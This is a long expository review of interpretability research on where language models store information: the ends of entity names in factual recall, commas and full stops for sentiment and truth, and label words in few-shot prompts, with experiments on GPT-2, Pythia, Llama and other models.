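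Although the decisive state is at the name's last token on average, for some names it is at the first word. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, that state is at "Windows", and the information seems to pass through "Media" on its way to the end of the prompt. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is at "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is at "Madame", so the model may be guessing France from the title. The causal mask lets the model look up a fact as soon as the words so far are informative enough, which is the case for "Windows", since it already suggests Microsoft, but not for "Beats", which could be the start of many things.

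Meng and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of noise, and when they also corrupted the token after the name. They tried to confirm the location by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the state at the end of a name would retrieve a new fact. These edits carried over best to other wordings when they targeted the last token of the name in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and others later showed that edits can also succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

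### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out at which layers the last position receives the information. They used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to either the name or the other words in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model.

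Blocking the name reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The information that the prompt asks about ownership therefore seems to reach the last position before anything specific to Beats Music does. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues also blocked all but one of the name's tokens. The model usually still made the same prediction when the unblocked token was the name's last, but the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when it was an earlier one.

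The 60% figure overstates the role of the name. In many prompts the name comes first, and blocking the first position does damage no matter which token is there. When Geva and colleagues left that position open, the largest drop was about 40%. The first position also inflated the effect of blocking the other words. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking them caused a drop of about 20% when the first position was included, and under 5% when it wasn't. The two peaks still came in the same order.

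To see what had accumulated at "Music", they used the model's output layer to turn a hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50% at the last token of the name and was much lower at the other positions they measured. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers cut the rate by about 88%, and cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

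With an attributes rate of 50%, fewer than half of the tokens may be true facts about the subject. Each subject's Wikipedia list had more than 1,000 tokens, and the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The ranking is also only an approximate reading of the state, especially in early layers. But the rise is large, and it occurs where knockout shows that the last position depends on the name.

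The last step is to pick out "Apple" from everything else associated with the company. In GPT-2, the answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention block's output to the last position for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. Just before this happened, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's own state, so attention does more than copy a top-ranked answer. In about 30% of these cases, a head's weights already linked a token of the name to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Some factual knowledge is therefore stored in the attention weights, as well as in the feed-forward blocks that Meng and colleagues emphasised.

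This route also appears in models without attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the same test to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models. Blocking information flow from the name's tokens to the last token in late-intermediate layers again made the right answer notably less likely.

### What a knockout can miss

Geva and colleagues warn of "information leakage": blocking a connection at one layer doesn't undo what passed between the same positions earlier. Like a detour through a third position, this can make a source look less important than it is. Suppose the information takes these routes through a 48-layer model (the layer numbers are invented):

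- "Beats" → "Music" in layers 1–6, then "Music" → "by" in layers 28–36
- "owned" → "by" in layers 2–10

A researcher who blocks one connection at a time would get these results:

| Blocked connection | Layers | Effect on "Apple" | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beats" → "by" | 28–36 | none | The model ignores "Beats" |
| "owned" → "by" | 28–36 | none | The model ignores the relation |
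| "Music" → "by" | 28–36 | large drop | The word "Music" supplies the answer |
| "Beats" → "Music" | 1–6 | large drop | "Music" holds information from "Beats" |

The first three conclusions are wrong. The answer depends on "Beats", even though the direct connection from "Beats" to the last position doesn't matter. The information from "owned" has already arrived by layer 28. Only the fourth test, which blocks a connection between two tokens of the name, shows why "Music" is so important.

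Geva and colleagues blocked a window of several layers at once to reduce leakage. When they blocked the relation words in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the prediction barely changed, probably because that information crosses in several layers. Very wide windows, though, interfere with much more than the transfer under study. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers, and the two peaks remained except when they blocked the relation words in single layers of GPT-2.

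### What happens to the pieces of a name

If "Music" comes to stand for the whole company, its hidden state may no longer contain the word "Music". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Meta's open models Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict the token there, the next token or one of the three before it.

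For most tokens, probes could still identify the current token and its neighbours through the early layers. At the last token of a name, probe accuracy dropped sharply, both for that token and for those before it. In "Star Wars", the state at "Wars" seems to lose information about the tokens "Star" and "Wars" just as the model forms a representation of the films. The state at "Star" doesn't show this drop. The same happens with words that the tokenizer splits. Llama-2 breaks "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful here, and the probes start to fail at the last piece.

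This looks like the opposite of Brunner and colleagues' result for BERT, where most tokens stayed identifiable up to the last layer. But their map had only a few dozen candidates, while these probes had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in Llama-2 and 128,000 in Llama-3. Erasure is also an average tendency. When Feucht and colleagues used it to search ordinary text for units the model treats as single words, they recovered under 2% of multi-token words.

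A token that a probe can't read may still be recoverable another way. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) gave a model only the state at a name's last token and a trained vector that prompts it to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but Phi-2, one of the best, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. So the state can identify a name well enough for the model to spell it, but it isn't a general record of the preceding tokens. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more to whether the model could reproduce it than how many tokens it had.

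The last token doesn't hold everything, however. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names without the original text and 93% with it. The spelling of a name may therefore remain spread over its tokens, where the model can copy it, while facts about the name collect at the last token. Morand and colleagues used Pythia and Phi models, whereas the erasure results come from other models.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests how the change happens. When the tokenizer splits a word, the hidden state at its final piece comes to resemble the model's vector for the whole word as a single token. For 70% of words, the output of a feed-forward block in at least one layer matched that vector, often before the hidden state did. Later layers seem to use this arrangement. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), the heads that copy the meaning of words attend to the ends of multi-token words.

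### When the last position stops needing the name

The information later moves again, from the name to the last position in the prompt. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but had no effect in the top third of the model.

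Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors. When they did this in roughly the top 30% of layers, the models still named capitals as accurately as before. But Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, maintained its accuracy at adding and subtracting single digits only when the replacement was limited to the top tenth of its layers. When they skipped attention from any layer upwards, its accuracy fell to chance. The layer at which earlier tokens stop mattering therefore depends on the task.

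Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the handover more directly, in four models and with eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols. The experiments copied states from one prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is", into another, such as "The capital of France is". Copying the state at "Japan" to the position of "France" changed the answer to "Tokyo" 90% to 100% of the time in the early and middle layers, but only 2% to 4% of the time in the late layers. Copying the state at the last position changed the answer about 2.4% of the time in the early layers and 88% to 97% of the time in the late layers.

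Agarwal also separated the relation from the answer. When the last state from "The official language of France is" replaces the last state in "The capital of France is" at a middle layer, the model answers "French". In a control that used the last state from the prompt about the language of Japan, the model still mostly answered "French" (79% to 86% of the time at the best layer) and rarely "Japanese" (at most 11%). The state at the last position encoded that the answer should be a language before it encoded which language.

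The next table gives the first layer at which each kind of copying worked more than 40% of the time, for at least two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Layers in model | Relation controls the last position from | Specific answer controls it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

At a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to 4–10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model. Geva and colleagues had found the same order with a different intervention, which makes the ordering fairly convincing.

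The high figures for the last position in late layers are less informative than they look, because the state there is so close to the output that it has nearly become the answer. In a related test, Agarwal copied in last-position states from unrelated prompts, and at their peak these also replaced the answer with their own 92% to 97% of the time. The collapse at the position of "France" is better evidence of a handover, because nothing forces it to happen. It is less clear what that position held beforehand. In all eight kinds of prompt, the relation comes before the item, so the state at "France" can already take in "capital of" and might contain "Paris" as well as the country.

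### Differences between models

Most of the early work used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each, and concentrated on the last token of the name. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs there generally had large effects, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek's further-trained versions of them, the effects of restoring early attention outputs stood out. Choe and colleagues concluded that attention contributes more to factual recall than feed-forward blocks do in these Qwen-based models.

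Their second test instead suggested that feed-forward blocks matter more. They restored the hidden state but corrupted the attention or feed-forward output at a single layer, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, corrupting attention reduced the recovered probability by 8%, compared with 84% for a feed-forward block. In a third test, they set one type of output to zero at five neighbouring layers and counted how many of the top 50 tokens still related to the subject. Early attention was again important for most Qwen models.

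Choe and colleagues trust the third test more because, they argue, information can get around a corrupted attention layer by other paths. The results may also be compatible. In a name like "Beats Music", attention has to bring "Beats" to the last token before a feed-forward block can look up the company. Restoring the output of attention supplies the gathered name, and the feed-forward blocks can then look up the company. The second test starts from a clean hidden state, which may already contain the gathered name, so damaging attention has little effect. If so, Qwen models gather names in a few early attention layers and still depend on feed-forward blocks for the facts, but the experiments don't settle this.

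A model's family is only a rough guide to how much early attention contributes. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and in the third test it mattered more than feed-forward blocks in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none explained the differences.

They also tried single-token names. The contrast between families remained, but in every model the word right after the name gained influence. They suggest that one position gives the model too little room to build up its knowledge of the subject, so some of that work moves to the next token. The rule that facts collect at the end of a name therefore holds less strictly for these names.

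Removing the causal mask changes what the name's position can hold. With the mask, the state at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" can't depend on "owned", so it has to be useful for any question about the company. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden words and let every position attend to every other. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts through one of them, LLaDA-8B, and found that attention in the first layer brings the wording of the relation to the name's position, where early feed-forward blocks use the name and relation together to look up the fact. Restoring that attention alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, and restoring feed-forward blocks 1 to 8 alone recovered 78%. Restoring both recovered 94%. When the name's tokens could attend only to the relation words in the first layer, that layer kept 84% of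 its effect.

### What a map labelled by word pieces gets wrong

Suppose a tool shades each token of a prompt more darkly the more its hidden state in a middle layer contributes to the answer. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the darkest token would probably be "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" and "le" is the last piece. This error is easy to notice because the letters "le" clearly don't indicate that a tower is in Seattle.

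"Beats Music" is easier to misread because its last token is an ordinary word. "Music" could be dark on the map because the state there depends on "Beats", or because the model connects music in general with Apple, perhaps through iTunes, whichever company the prompt names. Changing the first word would help distinguish these cases. If "Warner Music is owned by" also leads to "Apple", the word "Music" may well be enough. If the answer changes, the state at "Music" in the original prompt must have depended on "Beats".

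Adding up the scores for all the tokens of a name, and labelling the total "Beats Music", avoids this mistake. But it hides that only "Mitsubishi" mattered in "Mitsubishi Electric", and it misses whatever moves to the word after a single-token name. It also doesn't fix attribution for the relation. Geva and colleagues computed a gradient-based score for every position and layer of "Beats Music is owned by". "Owned" was relevant only in the first few layers, the name stayed relevant until deep in the network, and "by" had almost all of the score at the last layer. A reader who saw only the upper layers would think that the model had produced its answer without using the word "owned".

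Other scores can miss the important position entirely. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline value to the actual one, on prompts they had already traced. The resulting maps were scattered and revealed neither the last token of the name nor the middle feed-forward blocks. Someone who relied on these maps alone would have had no reason to examine that token, even though restoring a single state there recovers nearly half of the lost probability.

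## Sentiment: clause meaning stored at commas and full stops

Sentiment can be stored at tokens unrelated to it, whereas in factual recall, facts usually collect at part of the name they are about. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models copy the attitude a phrase expresses to commas, full stops and neutral nouns, where later layers use it. They called this the summarization motif.

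### Finding a direction for sentiment

To follow sentiment from one position to another, Tigges and colleagues needed a way to measure it in any hidden state. They generated film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", and collected the hidden states at the adjective. If $P$ is the set of positive reviews, $N$ the set of negative ones and $a_x$ the state at the adjective of review $x$, the simplest candidate for a sentiment direction is the difference between the two averages:

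$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x$$

They tried four other methods of finding the direction. The first takes the line between the centres of two clusters found without using the labels. The second takes the direction in which the states vary most, and the third uses the weights of a linear probe. The fourth, distributed alignment search (DAS), optimises the direction so that swapping the states' components along it between reviews changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical and a random direction scores close to 0.

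Projecting a hidden state onto one of these directions gives a sentiment score for its position, even if the token there is a comma. The score depends on context as well as the word. In "Don't doubt it", the score at "doubt" starts negative and turns positive in later layers.

A direction can be decodable without being used, so Tigges and colleagues also patched it on its own. If $d$ has length 1, the patched state is

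$$x' = x + \big((x_{\text{other}} - x)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

which gives $x$ the sentiment score of another review and leaves everything else in the state alone. In Pythia-1.4b, patching the DAS direction reversed the verdict on every template review. It also reversed 53.5% of verdicts on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from real film reviews with human labels. The other four directions reversed only 12% to 17% of the real ones. DAS has an advantage here because it selects for exactly this effect, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push hidden states outside their natural range.

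### The second "movie" in GPT-2

In the template review, the second "movie" can store the sentiment, but the first can't because it comes before the adjective. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to identify nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that contribute to the answer. Some of them attend directly from the last position to the adjective and verb. Two heads in layer 7 instead copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 then move it to the last position.

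This indirect route accounts for a small part of the computation. Patching the outputs of the two layer-7 heads only along the route through the later heads changed the logit difference by 7% for one head and 4% for the other. The prompt is short, and the last position can easily get information directly from "horrible" and "hated".

### Mood stories in Pythia

A harder task made the model depend more on summaries. In each story, one person "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and another "loves parties, and joins them whenever possible". Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with something like "Jack feels very". To choose between "excited" and "nervous", the model must track who likes parties. The smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b.

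Suppose Jack is the one who loves parties. At the last position, the five most important heads attend mainly to the second "Jack" and to "feels". At those two positions, heads attend mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The main route therefore seems to be:

1. The comma's position collects the information that Jack loves parties.
2. Heads in the middle layers copy it from the comma to the second "Jack" and "feels".
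3. Later heads copy it from there to "very", where the model predicts "excited".

Path patching supports the second and third steps. For two of the heads that write to "Jack" and "feels", cutting the path from the commas did more damage than cutting any other path tested. Tigges and colleagues found some of the heads involved in the first step but did not work out that step in detail.

### Patching the commas with attention frozen

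Tigges and colleagues compared the commas with the words before them by using pairs of stories with the preferences reversed, so that "John hates parties," became "John loves parties,". They patched only the value vectors and kept all attention weights unchanged. The model therefore attended to every position as much as before, but the patched positions supplied information from the other story.

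| Positions with values from the other story | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma, with the comma's values held fixed | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The comma is thus about as important as all the words before it combined. The two partial effects also add up to the full effect, as expected if the model gets part of the information from the words and part from the comma.

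Freezing attention was necessary because changing a comma can also change how much attention it gets. If later heads stopped attending to it, the patch would have little effect even though the original run relied on the comma. But the story has two such commas, one for each person, and a head at "Jack" has to attend to the right one by matching its query to the comma's key. The comma's state may therefore need to identify whose preference it holds. With attention frozen, the experiment can't detect that contribution or show whether the model would recover by attending to "loves" if the comma became useless. The 37% is the effect of what heads copy from the commas, which could be more or less than the damage from losing the commas altogether.

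Tigges and colleagues then tested whether distance matters. They ended each preference with a full stop and added irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles. To measure reliance on the summary, they divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the words before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text. It rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, where patching the full stops had a 15% larger effect than patching the words.

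The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the phrases less so. Its starting value of 0.29 is far below the ratio for the commas in the earlier test, which was almost 1 (37/38) without any added text. The stories differ in wording as well as punctuation, so the gap can't be attributed to the punctuation, but it suggests that small changes to a prompt can shift how much the model relies on a summary.

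### Real film reviews

The mood stories all follow one pattern, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the DAS direction from hidden states at every layer.

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Drop in logit difference |
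|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every position | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Entire comma state, replaced by the average comma | 81% | 17% |

Removing random directions everywhere changed both measures by less than 1%, so the damage isn't a general effect of changing hidden states. The last two rows are nearly the same, which suggests that almost everything the commas contribute to this task lies along the sentiment direction.

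The paper's abstract gives these losses as 76% and 36%. The figures differ because they measure the loss as a share of accuracy above chance. As the workshop version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), makes explicit, guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the model has only 50 points to lose:

$$\frac{100-62}{100-50}=0.76, \qquad \frac{100-82}{100-50}=0.36$$

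The abstract's claim that commas account for nearly half of the total effect is based on accuracy (36/76, or 47%). Measured by logit difference, they account for only a quarter (18/71). Accuracy reflects only the reviews whose label changes, so a small loss can look large if it changes the label in many close cases. Even a quarter is a lot for commas, especially as the researchers made no effort to choose reviews in which a comma follows the emotional phrase.

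### What an attention map would show

In the mood stories, the attention maps correctly show the comma as a carrier position. Attention to the comma remains large after scaling by the length of the value vectors, so the comma isn't just an attention sink like BERT's separator. The maps don't show that "loves" is the source token. A deletion score would probably identify "loves", but it wouldn't show the comma's role.

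The map for the last position highlights "Jack" and "feels". Later heads take Jack's preference from the position of the second "Jack" itself, two steps after it left the word "loves". A reader could easily conclude instead that the model uses the name to look up the preference earlier in the story, because the highlighted words are the ones a person might underline in a question about Jack's feelings. This map is easier to misread than one with weight on a comma, which looks strange enough to prompt a second look.

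### How much a full stop contains

Other studies have tried to reconstruct the preceding text from a single hidden state. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined the states of one token from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to write out the preceding text from it. Their score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

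where $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction. On Wikipedia text, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in the OPT, Phi and Llama models, while nouns were among the worst. The result for determiners doesn't fit a simple story about summaries at the ends of clauses, since "the" usually comes at the start of a phrase. Perhaps tokens with little meaning of their own just leave more room for context.

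McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set a stricter test by training a separate decoder to reproduce a sentence word for word from the hidden state at its full stop. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, at five depths in each. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even after the first layer. This task was easier than it sounds, because the sentences used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs and all had the same structure. With more varied sentences, the decoder still usually got more than half exactly right. The hidden state at the full stop therefore contains enough information to tell who helped whom, so it can encode several characters at once.

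McCoy and colleagues also edited these states. When they subtracted the part that represented one noun in its role and added the part for another noun in the same role, the decoder wrote the altered sentence. This intervention tests what the new decoder uses. As McCoy and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the original model reads anything from the full stop.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to a related habit in truthfulness research, where many probes for true and false statements use only the last token, on the assumption that the signal survives until then. The paper argues that in "Boston is in the US.", it makes more sense to probe where the statement becomes true or false than at the full stop. It also found that existing probes produced high-confidence scores at words like "the" and "of", before the sentence had claimed anything. A high probe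 score at the full stop therefore might not show that the model represents the statement's truth there either.

### When models use what is there

Evidence that models store a statement's truth at its full stop comes from interventions as well as probes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by a request to label them true or false. They then swapped in hidden states from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answer towards "true" when the states came from the city's name, from the statement's last word and full stop, or from the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The 7-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. The 70-billion-parameter model did so for cities, but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

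Marks and Tegmark also found that two probes can be equally good at detecting truth but differ in their effect on the model. A probe based on the difference between the average true and false states and one based on logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about equally well. When they added each probe's direction to the states at the end of a false Spanish statement in the 13-billion-parameter model, the first moved the answer 85% of the way to that of a true statement, but the second moved it only 33%.

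In the largest model, the first direction still moved the answer 81% of the way, even though patching had found no summary at the full stop for these statements. The intervention also covered the statement's last word, which may have held the verdict. Alternatively, later layers may respond to a strong enough truth signal wherever it is added. Either way, changing an answer by intervening at a position doesn't prove that the model normally stores the information there.

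McCoy and colleagues compared how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b uses different token positions on tasks such as arithmetic and turning sentences into the passive. When they replaced one word or number with another, editing only its own position worked nearly as well as editing every later position that held a trace of it. When they moved a word to a new role, for instance by making "polite" describe the economists instead of the tourists, editing only its own position worked much less well. Word identity thus seems to stay largely at the word's own position, while information about structure seems to be spread over several. Rewriting a sentence requires its exact words, so it may be an especially poor task for revealing summaries. Still, the result suggests that much of what a decoder can recover from a full stop is a redundant copy.

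### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether models use particular tokens by deleting them from the input. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong-4k, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "and".

| Model | MMLU, full text | No punctuation | No stop words | BABILong, full text | No punctuation | No stop words |
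|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 34.7% | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on the longer texts. The larger drop on long texts fits the finding that summaries matter more with distance, but it could also arise because punctuation separates facts, and a text of thousands of words without any is hard to follow. The small drops on MMLU are also hard to interpret, since the summaries may have moved to other words.

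To rule out lost meaning as the cause, Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o delete only the stop words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary. Accuracy still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. But for Mistral and Qwen on BABILong, this selective deletion lowered accuracy slightly more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark. This result is hard to explain if accuracy falls because the model loses tokens that store context.

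### Differences between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, compared three small models on the same text: GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They trained each model to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. To test whether the model needed the states at full stops and question marks, they set them all to zero, one layer at a time. To test whether those states were enough, they zeroed everything else instead.

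Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

The GPT-2 result is less striking because the question mark comes last in these puzzles. A causal model forms its answer at the last position, so in late layers that position should be both necessary and sufficient, whatever token is there. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

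Zeroing also gave a puzzling result at layer 4. GPT-2 answered well when every state except the question mark's was zeroed, but badly when only the full stops' states were. Restoring more of the other tokens made its answers worse. If the model had simply still needed facts held at the full stops, the question mark alone would not have been enough. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Mixing normal and zeroed states is also unnatural, which makes the result hard to interpret.

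In their other test, which avoids zeros, they replaced the state at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another prompt, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the full stop summarises its sentence, the model should answer as if the prompt contained "Ben is purple". In GPT-2, this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it worked about 20% of the time in most layers but about 60% at layer 4. In both models, replacing the words of the first sentence stopped working well at around the same layer, as expected if their information had moved to the full stop. In Gemma, replacing the full stop had almost no effect.

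Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the length of text each model can handle, or from Gemma's training to imitate a larger model. The first explanation doesn't match their list, in which DeepSeek can handle the longest texts (16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Gemma and 1,000 for GPT-2). The models also differ in size, architecture and how the researchers fine-tuned them, so comparing only three can't show which difference is responsible. McCoy and colleagues could decode simple sentences perfectly from full stops in a much larger Gemma model, but replacing the full stop had little effect on the Gemma model that Chauhan and colleagues tested.

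Training can also force a model to store information at punctuation. *SepLLM* (2024) describes a model in which each token can attend only to its neighbours, the first few tokens and separators such as commas and full stops. Information from other distant tokens has to pass through a separator. This shows that punctuation can carry such information, but not how much of it an ordinary model stores there.

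### What remains untested

The clearest evidence that ordinary models use these summaries comes from GPT-2 small, Pythia-2.8b and the Llama-2 family, all released by 2023. For the newer models that McCoy and colleagues studied, the tests on full stops alone show only what a separate decoder can recover. The tasks are also narrow, covering sentiment, one-line factual statements and, after fine-tuning, short logic puzzles. Work on line breaks in verse examines another kind of separator, but long conversations and computer code remain largely unstudied. The distance test, which gave the strongest hint that summaries matter more in longer texts, used at most 22 irrelevant tokens.

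The gap also affects newer tools. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) looks for interpretable features in the average hidden state of a whole conversational turn, so a full stop gets the same weight as any other token. The paper leaves open how this averaging interacts with information concentrated at a few positions. A useful experiment would be to edit a single fact in a current model's hidden state at one full stop, without freezing attention, and check whether the model's own answer changes.

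## Few-shot prompts: examples summarised at labels and separators

A few-shot prompt shows a language model a handful of worked examples before the text it has to deal with. To classify a film review, a researcher might write:

> Review: The acting was awful. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I laughed all the way home. Sentiment:

The model should continue with "positive". Its weights don't change, so anything it learns from the examples has to reach the last position through attention. Researchers call this in-context learning.

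Suppose a token attribution gives its highest score to "positive" in the second example. The label itself may matter because it is one of the possible answers. Its hidden state may also contain a summary of the preceding review, "A warm, funny film", much as a full stop can store the sentiment of a clause. If so, part of the score is due to "warm" and "funny".

### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that label words gather the content of their examples in shallow layers, and that the last position reads it from them in deep layers. They began with a saliency score for every attention weight:

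$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal L$ is the task loss, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. An attention weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it, so a large weight on an irrelevant value vector scores close to zero.

With $p_k$ for the position of the $k$-th of $C$ label words and $q$ for the last position, they averaged the scores over two kinds of connection:

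$$S_{wp} = \operatorname*{mean}_{k,\;j<p_k} I_\ell(p_k, j), \qquad S_{pq} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} I_\ell(q,p_k)$$

$S_{wp}$ measures flow from the preceding text into the labels, and $S_{pq}$ measures flow from the labels to the last position. In GPT-2 XL, $S_{wp}$ was high in shallow layers and declined in deeper ones, while $S_{pq}$ started low and became dominant. The pattern held for film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue, with one example per label and 1,000 test texts for each task.

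Wang and colleagues then stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. This changed the output of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J considerably when done in the first five layers, but made little difference in the last five. Blocking randomly chosen other words in the same way also made little difference.

Isolating a label also stops it from attending to "Sentiment:" and to earlier labels, so the damage may not come from losing the content of the examples. For one news article, the model's five most likely next tokens were normally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". When the labels were isolated in the first five layers, the top five became a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" still scored higher than the other three labels, so in this case isolation seems to have disrupted the answer format but not the model's choice of label.

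The evidence for the deep layers is a correlation. The label that received more attention from the last position tended to be the model's answer, with an AUC close to 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Keeping only a few hidden states

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the full examples, kept only the hidden states at the label words and at format words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and had the model classify new texts with no other access to the examples. For comparison, they gave the model the same label and format words as plain text without the reviews, so that the hidden states could contain nothing about the reviews.

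| What the model keeps from the examples | Accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Hidden states of label and format words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Hidden states of format words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, with the best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Label and format words as text only | 38.8% | 40.8% |

In GPT-J, the hidden states preserved nearly all the accuracy, while the bare words lost 16 points. The label or format positions must therefore hold information from the missing text, but the test doesn't separate the two. Label states alone were not enough, because the model then favoured common words like "the". The best random choice came within about three points of the labels in GPT-J, so labels are not the only words that store useful context.

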